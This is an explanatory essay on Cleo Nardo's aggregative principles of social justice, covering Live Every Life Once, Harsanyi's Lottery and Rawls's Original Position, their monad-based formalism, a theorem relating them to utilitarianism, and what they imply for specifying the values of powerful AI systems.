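# Cleo Nardo's "Aggregative Principles of Social Justice" and values for powerful AI

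## Three thought experiments and their common form

An aggregative principle of social justice says that people deciding on behalf of others should choose as if they would personally face everyone's lives, combined in some way into one. Cleo Nardo introduced the term in "Aggregative Principles of Social Justice", the first of three linked posts published around mid-2024 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

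Aggregative principles address an old problem in welfare economics and moral philosophy: how to get from what is good for each person to what a society should do. Nardo calls the decider a social planner, which might be a government choosing a tax rate or an environmental policy. The familiar approach is to write down a function that scores every possible state of society and have the planner pick the option with the highest score. Nardo regards that function as intractable to specify, and proposes that the planner rely instead on a judgement people make all the time, about what they would want for themselves. This requires a way to turn the fate of a whole population into the fate of one person, and three older thought experiments each supply one.

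### A sequence, a lottery and a veil of ignorance

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past, present and future, one after another in order of birth. A planner who expected to do this would hesitate to emit a pollutant that harms people thousands of years from now, because they would later live those people's lives. Nardo calls the resulting rule Live Every Life Once, or LELO.

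The idea is older than the book. MacAskill credits Georgia Ray's essay "The Funnel of Human Experience" (2018) and mentions a short story with a similar premise, Andy Weir's "The Egg" (2009). The name comes from the economist Loren Fryxell's paper "XU" (2024). In an Oxford seminar talk, *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, Fryxell (2019) supposed that a person experiences each alternative over time, and measured its utility by adding up the strength of preference from instant to instant. The idea probably goes back further. The philosopher Roger Crisp attributes the thought experiment to C. I. Lewis, and Gustav Alexandrie, a colleague of Fryxell's who commented on Nardo's posts, identifies the source as Lewis's *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation*. Nardo had not traced the reference.

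The economist John Harsanyi proposed the lottery in papers published in 1953 and 1955. His planner chooses as if a random draw will decide whose life they get. The chances can differ from person to person, but Harsanyi's Lottery usually gives everyone the same chance, so that the planner has no reason to favour anybody. Harsanyi meant the lottery to justify utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had shown no connection between the utilities in his theorems and people's well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.

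In John Rawls's Original Position, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people also choose without knowing who they will be. But here the planner knows only that they could turn out to be anyone, not how likely each possibility is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Rawls used the device to choose principles for a society's basic institutions, whereas Nardo lets the planner apply it to any option.

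Harsanyi and Rawls both saw how similar their two devices were. LELO seems different. Its planner faces no uncertainty, because everyone's lives and the order of births determine the future the planner imagines. That future is also very strange because it lasts for millennia, whereas the planner in the lottery or the original position ends up living one ordinary human life. A commenter on the first post pointed to a passage that makes LELO seem closer to the other two. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey explained partial belief in terms of repetition. On his account, someone who believes a thing to degree two-thirds acts as they would if they had to repeat the action three times, with the thing true twice and false once, and perhaps with no memory of the earlier rounds. Applied to lives, this means that a one-in-three chance of each of three lives calls for the same choice as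 living all three with one's memory wiped in between. Ramsey was writing about one person's gambles and did not extend the idea to societies.

### From a society to one life

Nardo's first post uses a single notation for all three thought experiments. A personal outcome is a full description of how things go for one individual, and P is the set of all personal outcomes. A social outcome describes how things go for the whole society, and S is the set of all social outcomes. Each thought experiment is a function ζ (zeta) from S to P, which takes a social outcome and returns the one personal outcome the planner is to imagine facing. That personal outcome is a life, or the prospect of one, in full detail rather than a score.

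The planner gets from a social outcome to a verdict in four steps.

1. Represent the population as a collection of people. LELO uses a list, the lottery a set of people with a probability attached to each, and the original position a bare set.
2. Replace each person in the collection with that person's outcome.
3. Combine the outcomes into one. LELO joins them end to end, the lottery makes them the prizes in a draw, and the original position leaves them as open possibilities.
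4. Judge the result as one's own prospect.

The function ζ covers the first three steps. For the fourth, Nardo adds a separate model, Π, of how a self-interested person chooses.

Suppose one policy would leave three people with welfare of 10, 10 and 1, and an alternative would leave all three at 6. A personal outcome is normally much richer than a single number, but using single numbers makes the steps easy to follow.

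| Principle | What the planner imagines facing under 10, 10, 1 | Score of 10, 10, 1 | Score of 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Every Life Once | A life at 10, another at 10, then one at 1 | 21 | 18 |
| Harsanyi's Lottery | A two-in-three chance of a life at 10, a one-in-three chance of a life at 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Rawls's Original Position | A life at 10 or a life at 1, with no odds given | 1 | 6 |

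The scores assume a planner who adds up welfare over a sequence of lives, averages it over a lottery, and judges by the worst case when there are no odds. ζ supplies only the second column, not these assumptions. A planner who dislikes risk enough to value each prize by the logarithm of its welfare would pick 6, 6, 6 under the lottery as well. One who expected a benefactor to choose among the open possibilities would pick 10, 10, 1 in the original position. Adding and averaging always rank these options the same way because each option has three people, which makes the sum three times the mean.

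### What each kind of collection builds in

The order of the lives matters if the planner is impatient. Suppose the planner counts each life half as much as the one before. Then 10, 10, 1 scores 10 + 5 + 0.25 = 15.25 and beats 6, 6, 6, which scores 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5. If the same three people are born in the reverse order, their lives score 1 + 5 + 2.5 = 8.5 and lose to 6, 6, 6, although nobody's welfare has changed. Nardo's own formula discounts by the length of the lives already lived, so with lives of 80 years, halving at each step corresponds to discounting the future by a little under 1% a year. That rate is hardly extreme, yet the thirty-first person in the line counts for less than a billionth as much as the first. Nardo calls this a "tyranny of the earlier". LELO usually uses birth order, but its definition allows any order, including the reverse.

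The lottery has weights instead of an order. Suppose a planner has 100 units of some resource to divide among three people, with a 20%, 35% and 45% chance of living their respective lives, and that utility is the logarithm of the amount received. Giving slightly more to a person with weight λ who already has r units then adds λ/r per unit to the planner's expected utility. At the best division this ratio is the same for everybody (otherwise the planner could gain by moving resources), so the amounts are proportional to the weights and the three people get 20, 35 and 45 units. Other utility functions with diminishing returns give different amounts, but a person with a larger weight still gets more. Equal weights give equal shares, which is why the usual version of the lottery requires them.

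In the original position the population is a set, which records which outcomes occur but not how often. The planner therefore faces the same prospect in a society with 100 rich people and one in abject poverty as in a society with one rich person and 100 in poverty. In either case they could be rich or poor, with no odds given. A planner who looks to the worst case will be indifferent between the two societies, and so will one who hopes for the best, because neither knows the numbers. Someone who thinks the second society is obviously worse is therefore objecting to the use of a set, rather than to the planner's attitude to uncertainty. Rawls considered limiting the set to heads of families, but that would still leave out how many people are rich or poor.

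### Monads and their algebras

So far, the three procedures differ only in the kind of collection and the way of combining. Nardo's main technical step is to turn both into variables using monads. A monad is a notion from category theory (the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them), and programmers also know it from languages such as Haskell.

A monad M has four parts. The first assigns to each set X a set M(X) of collections over X. The second lifts any function f on elements to a function f^M on collections by applying f to each member. If f maps each child to a birthday, f^M maps a class of children to the collection of their birthdays. The third turns a single element x into a collection η(x) that contains only x. The fourth, written μ, flattens a collection of collections into one collection. These operations must satisfy a few laws. For example,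 flattening three layers must give the same result whichever two layers are flattened first, and wrapping a collection in another layer and then flattening it must return the original collection.

An algebra of M is a rule α that reduces any collection of elements to a single element. It has to obey two laws.

- *Unit law:* α(η(p)) = p. Combining a collection of one life gives back that life, so in a society of one the planner simply faces that person's outcome.
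- *Associativity law:* α(μ(m)) = α(α^M(m)), for any collection of collections m. Pooling everybody and combining once must give the same result as combining within each group and then combining the groups' results.

The second law rules out the plain average as a way of combining lists of numbers. Pooled together, 10, 10 and 1 average 7. If the two tens are in one group and the 1 is in another, the groups average 10 and 1, which average 5.5. Society's verdict would then depend on how someone had sorted people into groups. Averaging satisfies the law when the collection carries weights, because the group of two then has weight two-thirds and the other one-third, and the result is 7 again. Averaging therefore fits the lottery's collections, which carry weights, but not LELO's, which don't.

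The general formula is

ζ(s) = α(γ(−,s)^M(π)).

Here s is the social outcome. The function γ takes an individual and a social outcome and returns what happens to that individual, so γ(−,s), with the first place left blank, sends each person to their outcome under s. The superscript M extends that function from people to collections of people. The symbol π is the collection that represents the population, such as the list of everyone in order of birth, and α combines the resulting collection of outcomes into one. The result doesn't depend on anything in s that makes no difference to any individual's outcome, even though Nardo allows social outcomes to contain such things.

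If M is lists, the formula gives LELO, and the algebras are monoids. If M is probability distributions, it gives the lottery, and the algebras are convex spaces. If M is nonempty finite sets, it gives the original position, and the algebras are semilattices. Other choices of M give other principles. For example, a multiset records how many times each element occurs but not the order, so replacing lists with multisets gives a variant of LELO in which birth order cannot matter. This variant requires that living one life and then another count as the same outcome as living them in the reverse order.

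A commenter doubted that monads were the right tool because they are so general. Any kind of collection might give a monad, the commenter argued, but many monads are not collections of anything. The commenter's example was a deliberately careless "monad" that, given the numbers 1 to 7, keeps 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with one placeholder. Nardo agreed that it would be too strong to call every monad a notion of collection, and offered a more standard example, the monad behind vector spaces, whose elements are combinations such as 2 milk + 1 eggs − 3 sugar. But Nardo added that in every monad except two degenerate ones, different elements have different trivial collections, so the collections over a set include a faithful copy of the set. The commenter accepted that this answered the strongest reasons for worry. It also rules out the commenter's example, which merges 3 with 4 and so cannot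 be a monad.

The vector-space example seems to me the more serious one for ethics.

A weight can be negative there, and a planner who adds up weighted welfare would gain from the misfortunes of anyone with a negative weight. The laws for monads and algebras don't rule this out. Nardo rules it out with a separate requirement called monotonicity. Combining better lives must yield a better result, as judged by the self-interested planner, than combining worse ones. Much of the framework's moral content is in this requirement, and each new way of combining lives has to satisfy it separately.

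Nardo rejects, on similar grounds, the idea that fusing two outcomes means facing both at once, as someone might play tennis while listening to Bach. Many pairs of lives cannot be combined this way. For example, nobody can both have a PhD and have no higher education. Even where lives can be combined, living every life simultaneously would be so alien that Nardo doubts people's preferences about it would reflect anything that matters morally.

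### Averaging lives inside a language model

Two examples in the first post use the inner workings of a language model. The more detailed one starts from the idea that the average of two outcomes can be a definite outcome rather than a gamble between them. For example, the average of winning £1 and winning £100 is winning £50.50. It is harder to say what lies halfway between being happily married with two children and a dull career, and being single and childless with a fulfilling career. Nardo suggests using a large language model such as GPT-3 to find the answer, because it represents the meaning of a text internally as a long list of numbers, called activations, which are easy to average.

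The planner would write a short description of each person's life, run the model on each description without generating any text, and record the activations at some chosen point. The planner would then take the weighted average of these activations across the population and search for a new description that reads like plausible text and whose activations lie close to the average. This search is the hard part. The planner then chooses as if they would live the life in that description. Because the blended life is certain, the planner's aversion to risk doesn't affect the choice, which distinguishes this principle from Harsanyi's Lottery.

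How much the average preserves depends on how many numbers represent each life. If a single number represents the person's utility, the method reduces to comparing average utilities, which raises the problem of measuring one person's utility against another's. If there is one number for every possible life history, the method reproduces Harsanyi's Lottery, which has far too many possibilities to think through. Nardo hopes that a representation between the two would keep the features people care about and still be small enough to work with.

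The argument then depends entirely on monotonicity, the condition that if one blended life is worse than another, at least one of the people behind it has a worse life too. Nardo presents this as a desirable property of the model's activations, but gives no proof or experiment showing that any model has it. There is no obvious reason to expect it. Language models learn to represent text, and the text closest to the average of a contented surgeon and a miserable prisoner could well describe a prison doctor, whose life need not improve when the prisoner's does.

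The other example fuses two lives by keeping the larger value at each position in the string of numbers, instead of averaging them. If the positions stood for wealth, sickness and number of children, the fused life would have the richer person's wealth, the sicker person's sickness and the larger number of children. Nardo points out that with a language model's activations the result would depend on the choice of axes, and suggests learning a new set of axes on which the method gives an appropriate principle.

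### The same people in every outcome

Nardo assumes that every social outcome contains the same finite set of individuals, and leaves varying populations to future work. This is a large omission because MacAskill's thought experiment is about future generations, and policies that reach far into the future usually affect how many people will live. Nardo also writes that aggregative principles seem less prone than utilitarianism to the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members flourish. That claim compares populations of different sizes, which the formulas in the first post do not yet cover.

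Some of the principles would be easier than others to extend to populations of different sizes. LELO uses a list, which can grow or even be empty, so it would represent a society with nobody in it as an empty life of no duration. The lottery needs a probability distribution over at least one person, and the original position needs a set that Nardo requires to be nonempty, so neither would give a planner weighing extinction a prospect to evaluate. Total and average welfare could also rank outcomes differently. Adding a fourth person with welfare 3 to the group at 10, 10 and 1 raises the sum from 21 to 24 but lowers the mean from 7 to 6.

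## Nardo's case for letting human choice decide

The function ζ determines which life the planner imagines, but not how the planner chooses between imagined lives. Nardo uses Π, the model of how a self-interested person chooses, for that second step, and most of the case against maximising a score depends on Π rather than ζ.

### The two rules

Both rules start from a set X of options, such as tax rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A function f, which Nardo calls the social context, gives the social outcome f(x) that would follow from each option x. A rule for the planner has to turn f into a set of permitted options.

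The utilitarian rule uses a function u that gives every social outcome a number, and permits the options x for which u(f(x)) is highest. Nardo uses "utilitarian" very broadly, so the number could measure total welfare or gross world product.

The aggregative rule puts ζ in place of u, and Π in place of the instruction to maximise. If the planner chooses x, the personal outcome they imagine facing is ζ(f(x)). Doing this for every option gives what Nardo calls a personal context, an assignment g of a personal outcome to each option, and Π(g) is the set of options a self-interested human might choose when facing g. The planner may therefore choose anything in

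Π(ζ∘f),

where ζ∘f means applying f and then ζ. If some options lead to finding a dollar and the rest to drowning in a swamp, Π presumably returns only the options that lead to the dollar.

People don't always choose as if they were maximising something, and Π can represent this. Nardo imagines someone who chooses a walk with a friend over a dinner party or staying home alone, but chooses the party over the walk when staying home is not an option. No fixed ranking of the three options would produce both choices.

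### Two guarantees and a construction

Nardo derives two guarantees from the aggregative rule.

- *Prohibition:* if there is no personal context in which a human might choose x, the planner may not choose x in any social context.
- *Permission:* if a human might choose x in every personal context, the planner may choose x in every social context.

The proofs are short. For any f, ζ∘f assigns a personal outcome to each option, so it is one of the personal contexts. An option that belongs to Π(g) for every personal context g therefore belongs to Π(ζ∘f), and an option that belongs to Π(g) for no g is missing from Π(ζ∘f). Neither proof depends on what ζ is, so the guarantees hold even for a badly designed ζ, which Nardo counts as a safety feature. But they would also hold if ζ always returned the king's life, regardless of everyone else's, so they are no evidence that the rule is fair.

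A maximiser offers neither guarantee. If u is not constant, some outcome s⁺ scores higher than some other outcome s⁻. For any nonempty set A of options, there is then a social context in which every option in A leads to s⁺ and every other option leads to s⁻, so the utilitarian rule permits exactly the options in A. If A contains only the option of torturing an innocent person, the planner must torture. If A contains everything except saving a child from a burning building, the planner must not save the child. In Nardo's jumping example, a jump of exactly 45 cm leads to s⁺ and all other options lead to s⁻, so the planner must jump 45 cm and not 46 cm, although people can't control their jumps that finely. The aggregative rule treats the two jumps alike whenever Π does.

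A mistake in u can cause the same problem. For any option in a given context, some u ranks it best, such as one that gives 1 to that option's outcome and 0 to everything else. Even a well-meant u could have terrible implications if the planner has enough power. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* points out that a powerful utilitarian could find a better use for the atoms in human bodies, such as arranging them to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible.

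A utilitarian can object that the two-outcome construction relies on contexts that could never arise. In the first post, Nardo's example of S is the set of all possible physical configurations of the universe across time. An outcome described that fully includes what the planner did, so torturing somebody and leaving them alone cannot lead to the same outcome. A utilitarian who thinks torture is always wrong can then give a terrible score to every outcome in which the planner tortures. But this blocks the construction only if somebody writes the prohibition into u, whereas Nardo's planner is supposed to get it from Π.

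### How much the guarantees cover

The prohibition guarantee applies only if a human would refuse the act in every personal context. Nardo's example supposes that a human would never torture an innocent person, whatever the personal consequences. But real people have tortured for pay and out of fear. If the modelled human might torture in even one personal context, the guarantee no longer applies, and whether the planner may torture then depends on ζ and the details of the case.

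The dollar and the swamp show how easily this can happen. Suppose torturing someone leads to the dollar and every other option leads to the swamp. If people would take the dollar, torture is not always forbidden. Now suppose that doing nothing leads to the swamp and every other option leads to the dollar. Nobody would choose to do nothing, so Nardo's candidate for an option that is always permitted fails too. This repeats the two-outcome construction with personal outcomes instead of social ones. The guarantees cover only options that people would refuse, or be willing to choose, regardless of what they would get.

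Nardo thinks people always refuse some options because they violate a moral constraint, are impossible, or are unthinkable, a notion Nardo takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. That is plausible for some acts and some people. But Π is supposed to model a self-interested person, and self-interest doesn't explain why anyone would drown rather than torture someone, so the model needs to include scruples as well. The imagined planner would also be more strongly tempted to abandon those scruples than any real person has been, because under LELO an act that benefits a billion people gives the planner a billion better lives.

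The prohibition guarantee also applies only to the option x, not to the outcome f(x), so a planner who would never torture anyone might still sign a budget that closes the office responsible for preventing torture in prisons. Nardo's examples of what a planner might choose include tax rates, military actions and the parameters of a neural network. Nobody objects on principle to a particular tax rate or list of parameters in itself, so for most of what a government or an AI would decide, the guarantee rules out nothing.

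Nardo offers the permission guarantee as an answer to the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. If the guarantee did apply to doing nothing, the planner would always be permitted to do nothing, however many people died. That rule may be tolerable for a private citizen, but it is a bad one for a health ministry in an epidemic.

### Where the complexity goes

Nardo's most direct argument about AI is in the third post, and concerns how much information it would take to write u down. Nardo measures this by description complexity, the amount of information needed to pick out an object in a basic physical language, one with no words for things like happiness or fairness. Write K for this amount and Ψ for the planner's whole rule. Anyone who has u and the instruction to maximise can reconstruct the rule, so

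K(Ψ) ≤ K(u) + K(argmax) + a small constant,

where argmax is the operation of picking the options with the highest score. An adequate rule has to reflect everything that matters in social decisions, including which outcomes are valuable, how valuable they are, and how to deal with uncertainty and the distant future. K(Ψ) is therefore enormous. But argmax takes only a few symbols to define, so nearly all the information has to be in u. Nardo concludes that designing a superintelligent AI by specifying a suitable utility function is infeasible, and cites essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about how much a simple-sounding wish leaves out.

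For the aggregative rule the corresponding bound is

K(Ψ) ≤ K(ζ) + K(Π) + a small constant.

The left-hand side is as large as before, but Π already contains a lot of information about what people value and how they reason, so ζ can be simple. "Join all the lives end to end in order of birth" is a short instruction, at least for someone who knows what a life is.

This replaces the problem of obtaining u with the problem of obtaining Π. Nardo thinks Π is easier to obtain, because which options a person might choose is a matter of fact, whereas choosing u requires value judgements. Researchers could study Π with behavioural experiments, economic models and brain imaging, or train a neural network on a large record of human choices.

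But a utilitarian could use the same record. Economists routinely infer utility functions from choices, and a planner could infer one here, apply it to ζ(s), and maximise the result without anyone writing the function by hand. So the complexity argument is a good argument against hand-written values but a much weaker one against maximising.

One advantage of Nardo's approach is that ζ lets the planner use the plentiful data on personal choices. People choose between prospects for themselves all the time and live with the results, but hardly anyone chooses between whole societies, and those who think about such choices disagree. A model's errors also do less harm when the planner imitates people instead of maximising. A maximiser searches for the option with the highest score, which tends to turn up options the model has overrated, while a planner following Π needs only a prediction of what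 a person would do.

None of this shows that Π contains the right information, because a model can be complex and still leave out what matters morally. A good model of self-interested choice would include facts about brand loyalty and fear of spiders, but might include nothing about whether a criminal deserves punishment. If a moral consideration has no counterpart in people's concern for their own lives, it has to come from ζ, which would then no longer be simple.

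### A proof that is hard to find

Nardo also argues that maximising can require more computation than any planner could do. Suppose the planner must submit a 1,000-bit string in response to a mathematical statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A string encoding a valid proof leads to a great outcome, a string of zeros to an acceptable one, and any other string to a bad one. If a valid proof of that length exists, the utilitarian rule requires the planner to submit it.

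Checking a proposed proof is easy, but there are 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible strings. Nardo shows that deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete, so an efficient general method would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. A self-interested human would have little hope of finding the proof and would submit the zeros to be safe, so the aggregative rule permits submitting them.

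Goldbach's conjecture is a slightly odd example, because the argument works only for a statement whose proof is short but very hard to find. A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text, and if no proof of the conjecture is that short, the utilitarian rule also picks the zeros.

Utilitarians usually reply that their theory defines what makes an act right and need not also be a procedure for making decisions, a point Nardo takes from a 1971 paper by R. E. Bales. On this view, the proof would be the right string to submit, but a planner who can't find it should do the best they can, which here means submitting the zeros. Nardo accepts that this is fair but still counts it as an advantage of aggregative principles that they guide action in such cases. The advantage looks small, since both planners submit the same string.

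A more serious problem for Nardo is that the aggregative rule permits only what the modelled human might choose. If an AI can find the proof and the human can't, the AI must still submit zeros under the rule. It also couldn't make a drug that no unaided person would have thought of making. To benefit from the AI's abilities, its designers would have to model a person who has those abilities, or who has an AI adviser. That is a step towards idealising human choice, which Nardo is wary of.

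### Whose choices, and about what

Nardo considers it a serious objection to aggregativism that it needs an accurate model of human choice. A planner can maximise a given u without knowing any psychology, but to apply Π they must know what a person would do in a vast range of situations. Nardo replies in part that planners can consult their own intuitions. Few people have strong feelings about a society with a billion healthy people and a billion sick ones, but most do about an even chance of being sick themselves. Nardo grants that people often predict their own choices badly.

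Π is a model of "a human", but humans differ. If the planner models many people and permits whatever any of them might choose, one person willing to torture is enough to make torture permissible. If it permits only what all of them might choose, it may permit nothing, because cautious and bold people may have no option in common. Picking one person to represent everyone raises the question of who should decide for a society, which is close to the problem the theory set out to solve. In a comment, Nardo calls the model a free variable and suggests using someone unusually good at delaying gratification, or training a neural network to be more patient than the people it imitates. That flexibility is useful, but choosing the model requires a value judgement, and Nardo had hoped that Π would be a matter of fact.

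The model would also have to predict choices about prospects that nobody has faced. More than 100 billion people have been born so far, so under LELO it would have to predict what someone would choose if they were going to live for trillions of years. Nardo objects in *Aggregative Principles of Social Justice* that living every life simultaneously is too alien a prospect, and this objection seems to apply to living them in sequence too. Nardo answers that people can at least imagine such a future and feel excited or horrified by it, which they can't do with a utility of 3.27 × 10^10. But how someone feels about a trillion-year life is weak evidence of what they would do if they really faced one. There may not even be a fact about what they would do, if a mind that could take in such a prospect would no longer choose as ordinary humans do. Harsanyi's Lottery is less demanding because every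 prize is a life of ordinary length, though a one-in-eight-billion chance of a particular life is still far outside everyday experience.

A neural network trained on recorded choices, as Nardo suggests, would still have this problem. Nobody in the records was ever offered a second lifetime, so a planner using LELO would rely on the network far outside its training data.

If the network were a language model, it would also produce probabilities, whereas Nardo's Π is just a list of what a person might choose. A language model gives every option a probability above zero, so it would rule nothing out unless someone set a cut-off. Whether the planner may torture could then depend on whether the cut-off was one in a thousand or one in a million.

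### Setting an AI's values in practice

These questions matter for AI because AI systems may end up in something like the planner's position. Forethought's *The Importance of AI Character* predicts that AI systems will become involved in almost all of the world's most important decisions.

Developers in 2026 give their models values by describing the character they want in ordinary language and training the model towards it, rather than by writing a utility function. Anthropic trains its Claude models using one such description, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which warns that their behaviour might not always live up to it. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein 2026) puts its length at more than 20,000 words. That is very short for a complete account of ethics, but it can be short because the model has already learned from human writing what words like "honest" and "harm" mean.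 One participant in *Dialogue*, a published exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept, goes further and argues that frontier models have grasped what it is to be good, rather than merely mirroring human values. Nardo's complexity argument assumes a language without high-level concepts, and developers no longer have to work in one. They have in effect followed Nardo's advice to learn the complicated part from data. But the data include what people have written about right and wrong as well as how they choose for themselves, so developers have less need of ζ to get from self-interest to ethics.

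Nardo does not seem to have later proposed an aggregative principle as a target for training AI. The closest further statement is a set of questions to Tamsin Leake about QACI, an alignment proposal. As Nardo describes it, an ideal reasoner would predict how a long chain of copies of a trusted person would answer the question of what reward function an AI should maximise, and training would then produce an AI that maximises that function. Nardo asked why the last step was necessary, and whether it would be better to use the model of the human directly as the superintelligence. Nardo thought an AI that sampled its actions from that model would be the most human-like version of the plan, since it would involve no maximising unless the human asked for it. Like aggregativism, Nardo's alternative replaces the maximiser with a model of human choice. But it has no ζ, so the modelled person says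 what the AI should do without having to imagine living anybody else's life.

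## The utilitarian case: rational choosers make the difference disappear

MacAskill, Harsanyi and Rawls used their thought experiments to support theories that rank societies by a score. In the second post, Nardo explains how the thought experiments can support such theories. One planner chooses as a self-interested person would when facing everyone's combined lives, and another maximises a suitable u. Under three conditions, the two planners permit exactly the same options.

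### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs a counterpart of α that works on numbers, which Nardo calls β. It reduces a collection of numbers to one number, for example by adding them up.

1. *People maximise a personal utility.* Some function v gives every personal outcome a number, and people choose the options with the highest number: Π(g) = argmax(v∘g).
2. *The utility of a combined outcome is the combination of the separate utilities.* Combining the lives and then scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each life and then combining the scores: v∘α = β∘v^M.
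3. *Social utility combines personal utilities in the same way.* The score of a society is what β returns for the utilities of its members: u(s) = β((v∘γ(−,s))^M(π)).

The proof takes the definition of ζ and rewrites it:

v(ζ(s)) = v(α(γ(−,s)^M(π))) = β(v^M(γ(−,s)^M(π))) = β((v∘γ(−,s))^M(π)) = u(s).

The first step follows from the definition of ζ and the second from condition 2. The third holds because replacing each person with their outcome, and then each outcome with its utility, is the same as replacing each person with their utility directly. The last step follows from condition 3. So v∘ζ = u, and condition 1 then gives Π(ζ∘f) = argmax(v∘ζ∘f) = argmax(u∘f), which is the utilitarian rule.

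Only the first two conditions concern how people choose. The third picks out the utilitarian theory that the aggregative principle will match.

| Principle | Condition 2 | Matching theory |
|---|---|---|
| Live Every Life Once | The utility of living p and then q is v(p) + v(q), and an empty life has utility 0 | Total utilitarianism |
| Harsanyi's Lottery | The utility of a chance λ of p, and otherwise q, is λv(p) + (1 − λ)v(q) | Average utilitarianism |
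| Rawls's Original Position | The utility of p or q, with no odds given, is the smaller of v(p) and v(q) | Rawls's difference principle, which Nardo takes to mean making the worst-off person as well off as possible |

### Where real people break the second condition

People break the condition for LELO in several ways. They care about order, since most would rather learn than unlearn and see their lives improve than decline. They discount the future. They also value novelty. Someone who has just read either *Moby Dick* or *Oliver Twist* would rather read the other next than reread the first. If utilities simply added up, they would prefer the same book in both cases.

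Nardo's main example for the lottery is the value of certainty. A person might not much mind whether they die on Monday or Tuesday, but still hate not knowing which. The lottery is then worse than either outcome, so its value can't be a weighted mean of theirs. Nardo still thinks people come much closer to satisfying the condition for the lottery than the one for LELO, and points out that mainstream economics assumes it.

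In the original position, condition 2 requires complete pessimism. A prospect that might be a comfortable life or a life of torture would have to be as bad as certain torture, although most people would prefer to have the chance of a comfortable life. Nardo still accepts the condition as roughly true, on the grounds that we can do little with a set of possibilities except look at the worst. But a person could give half the weight to the worst case and half to the best, so that a prospect of 1 or 10 scores 5.5. This rule violates associativity, because combining 1 with 10 and then combining the result with another 10 gives 7.75, whereas the pooled set still contains only 1 and 10 and scores 5.5. No value of β therefore fits someone who is partly hopeful.

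Nardo concludes that aggregative principles will roughly agree with their utilitarian counterparts because the conditions are roughly true. This inference is safer for the lottery than for LELO. If v is within ε of the weighted mean for every lottery, the planner's score for a society is within ε of its average utility, whatever its population. Under LELO, an error of up to ε each time one life follows another can add up to (n − 1)ε over n lives.

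Discounting is worse still. Alexandrie pointed out in a comment that a utilitarian who likes discounting can build it into the score. Nardo agreed, but added that LELO discounts by the years that earlier people have lived rather than by the calendar, and counted this in LELO's favour. About four babies are born every second, so at a discount rate of 1% a year, with lives of 80 years, a baby born one second later than another would count for about 4% as much. Over an afternoon, a person with that discount rate comes close to just adding up utilities, but a planner who applies it to a whole population in this way is nothing like a total utilitarian.

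### What follows from maximising alone

The first condition is enough to make any aggregative principle utilitarian in Nardo's broad sense. If people maximise v, then whatever v is, the planner maximises v∘ζ, which is a function u that scores social outcomes. A planner who discounts, craves novelty and hates uncertainty would still be a utilitarian, though with an unusual u. The other two conditions determine only whether u is a familiar utility function.

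Nardo's two guarantees also become vacuous, because a maximiser with at least two options has no option that it always refuses and none that it is always willing to choose. This follows from the two-outcome construction, which works for any v that is not constant.

The dispute with utilitarianism in the broad sense is therefore about whether Π should maximise anything. Nardo answers in the comments that a moral theory should be exactly as consequentialist, impatient, risk-averse and biased towards inaction as self-interested people are. Utilitarians can accept that people have these traits and still ask why a planner should share them.

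### What we ought to prefer

Alexandrie pressed that question. On this view, morality is about which preferences we ought to have. Morality presumably doesn't require us to be irrational, so these preferences are rational. Rational preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Real people often violate the axioms, but this doesn't matter because Alexandrie uses them as standards rather than as descriptions.

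The axioms require a person to rank any two prospects, without cycles. Small enough changes in probability must not overturn a strict preference (continuity), and mixing two prospects with a third in the same proportion must not change which is better (independence). Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the mean of some function v, which conditions 1 and 2 require for Harsanyi's Lottery. So a rational planner with an equal chance of living each life maximises average utility, and when the population is fixed this also maximises the total.

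Harsanyi's second argument doesn't use the lottery. His 1955 theorem assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Rejecting the thought experiment is therefore not enough to avoid the utilitarian conclusion.

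Another commenter argued that the utilitarian choice maximises expected welfare for everyone behind the veil of ignorance, not just the planner, so any departure from it is worse in expectation for all of them. That is true, but people behind the veil may not want to maximise expected welfare. The axioms allow the cautious planner to value prizes by their logarithms and so pick 6, 6, 6 over 10, 10, 1, even though the second option has higher expected welfare.

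The same example illustrates Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, they regard expected utility theory as ordinal, meaning that any increasing transformation of a person's utility function represents their preferences over lotteries equally well. The cautious planner ranks the two societies by the mean logarithm of welfare, 1.54 and 1.79. Ranking them by the geometric mean of welfare, 4.6 and 6, always leads to the same choices, but the planner no longer seems to be adding up anybody's utility.

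Fryxell's measure, strength of preference added up over time, is less open to this objection. Given certain axioms about preferences over experiences, it is fixed except for the choice of unit, so nobody can replace it with its logarithm. A separate ethical postulate then makes social preferences utilitarian in this measure. Alexandrie cites Fryxell's later paper for the claim that LELO also implies utilitarianism if the planner's preferences over time satisfy plausible axioms. Nardo replied that Fryxell avoids the problem of order only by imposing an unrealistically strong rationality condition.

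Being unrealistic is no objection to a standard, so a better reply is that it may be perfectly rational to care about the order of events in a life. *Well-Being and Time* argues that the value of a period of life depends on the order of its events and the story they form, not just on the sum of how well its moments go. On that view, it is no mistake to prefer a life that climbs out of a deprived childhood to one with the same moments in reverse. The expected-utility axioms also allow this preference, because they restrict how people rank gambles between whole lives, not how the parts of a life add up. Alexandrie's argument is therefore considerably stronger for the lottery than for LELO.

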